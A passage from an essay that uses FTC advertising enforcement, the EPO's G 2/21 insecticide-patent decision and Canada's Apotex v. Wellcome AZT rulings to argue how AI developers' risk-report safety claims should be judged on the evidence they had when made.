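Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that the FTC brought more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. The same standards apply to claims made to other businesses. She also writes that the advertising industry's review body has raised concerns about productivity claims based on users' impressions instead of measurements. METR made a similar objection to Anthropic's survey.

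The FTC wrote its policy for advertising, not risk reports. But people who read "very low" in a risk report also assume that the company had good evidence when it wrote that.

### An insecticide patent

European patent law is more willing to accept later evidence. The main decision is the EPO's *G 0002/21 (Reliance on a purported technical effect for inventive step (plausibility))* (2023), usually called G 2/21, in which the European Patent Office's Enlarged Board of Appeal considered a patent on mixtures of insecticides. The owner said that two chemicals together killed more insects than one would expect from their separate effects. To calculate the expected figure, it used Colby's equation:

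E = X + Y − XY/100

Here X and Y are the percentages of insects that each chemical kills alone. If one kills 40% and the other 50%, the mixture is expected to kill 70%. A mixture that kills 85% is synergistic.

Both sides in the dispute relied on test data from after the filing date. The patent would survive if the owner's later data counted and fail otherwise. Earlier decisions had conflicted on whether such data could count. Some allowed them only if a specialist reading the application at the filing date would have had reason to expect the effect. Others allowed them unless the specialist would have had reason to doubt it, and a few rejected both tests.

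The Board decided that nobody may disregard evidence of an effect solely because it came after the filing date. But the patent owner can only rely on the effect to show that the invention wasn't obvious if a skilled person with the field's general knowledge could derive the effect from the original application, as something that its technical teaching covers and that the same original invention embodies.

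The Board acknowledged that these criteria were abstract. Just Patent Law (2023) notes that later data will often do little to show that a patent owner meets them, because they depend on what a specialist would have understood at the filing date. epi Information's *Reliance on a purported technical effect for inventive step* says the difficulty is to deny applicants an unfair advantage while still letting them defend a patent when circumstances change unexpectedly.

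The rules are stricter when the question is whether the application disclosed enough for others to carry out the invention. If a patent claims that a substance treats a disease, the original application must contain the proof, particularly if a specialist wouldn't find the effect credible without data. The EPO says later evidence can't make up for missing proof.

The useful part of G 2/21 for safety claims is its requirement that later evidence support the original claim. Suppose a developer rates the risk from a model as low because the model has too little knowledge of biology to help anyone make a weapon. A year later, tests show that it has plenty, but that its filters have blocked every dangerous request. The rating may have been correct, but the new evidence supports a different argument for it. METR's later evidence about Opus 4.6 fits the original claim much better, because Anthropic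 had also argued from what the model couldn't do.

G 2/21 is a less suitable guide than the FTC's rule to whether the original claim was a good one. Later experiments can help a patent office decide whether an invention deserves a patent. But people who use an AI model rely on the developer's claim before later experiments are done, so they need the kind of protection that the FTC's rule gives customers.

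### The Wright brothers and a drug for HIV

In *Apotex Inc. v. Wellcome Foundation Ltd* (2000), Canada's Federal Court of Appeal made the best argument for giving full credit to a claim that proves true. The case concerned Glaxo/Wellcome's patent on using AZT, a known compound, to treat and prevent HIV infection. Competitors argued that the company had guessed that the drug would work. The court held that an invention was useful enough for a valid patent if the owner could show, when somebody challenged the patent, that the invention worked or that its success could be soundly predicted.

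One of the judges compared the case to an imaginary patent by the Wright brothers for a flying machine. Critics at the time might have called the idea unsound, but by the trial everyone would know that aeroplanes fly. He thought it would be "illogical" for a court to ignore that knowledge and strike down the patent.

The argument has force beyond patents. Reviewers judge the evidence at release using the beliefs of their time, which may be wrong. An AI developer that understands its model better than anyone else could look overconfident until later research proves it right. If reviewers refused to reconsider their judgment, they would reward people for sharing the common mistakes of their field.

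In *Apotex Inc. c. Wellcome Foundation Ltd* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a patent owner can't use later proof to support speculation and "thereby to turn dross into gold". The public gives an inventor a monopoly in return for useful knowledge, and a lucky guess isn't enough. The court also thought it unfair to grant patents first and leave challengers to prove that the inventions don't work. Developers put a similar burden on users when they release models hoping to prove them safe later.

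But the court didn't require complete proof at the time of filing. An inventor could rely on a "sound prediction", which required a factual basis, a sound line of reasoning from those facts to the expected result, and proper disclosure. Glaxo/Wellcome met this standard. On 6 February 1985 it had a draft application but, as the trial judge found, only a belief that AZT might be useful against AIDS. On 1 March it received results from the US National Institutes of Health showing that the drug worked against HIV in human cells in the laboratory. It already had results from tests in mouse cells, and it understood how the drug could stop the virus from copying itself. The drug was no more effective than it had been in February, but when Glaxo/Wellcome filed in Britain on 16 March, it had enough evidence for a sound prediction.

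The court therefore upheld most of what was left of the patent without giving the company credit for later success. It added that even sound predictions can be wrong, and that the patent would have been invalid if AZT had proved useless. Under this approach, a patent needs both adequate evidence at filing and an invention that works. American law was less strict. A US court had upheld the American patents, saying it didn't matter whether the company had reasonable grounds, before it received the results, to believe that the drug would work.

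The requirement of a sound prediction also answers the Wright brothers example. Before they built a powered aeroplane, the brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and flew gliders. They had facts and a line of reasoning, so they didn't need later success to justify their confidence, whatever their critics thought. An inventor with only a drawing and a strong feeling would need later success to justify his confidence, but so would all the inventors who felt equally sure and whose machines never flew.

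An AI developer that made a claim too early can republish it with the new evidence and a new date. Customers can rely on the claim from that date, and anyone can still read the original document to see how the developer reasons when the evidence is incomplete.
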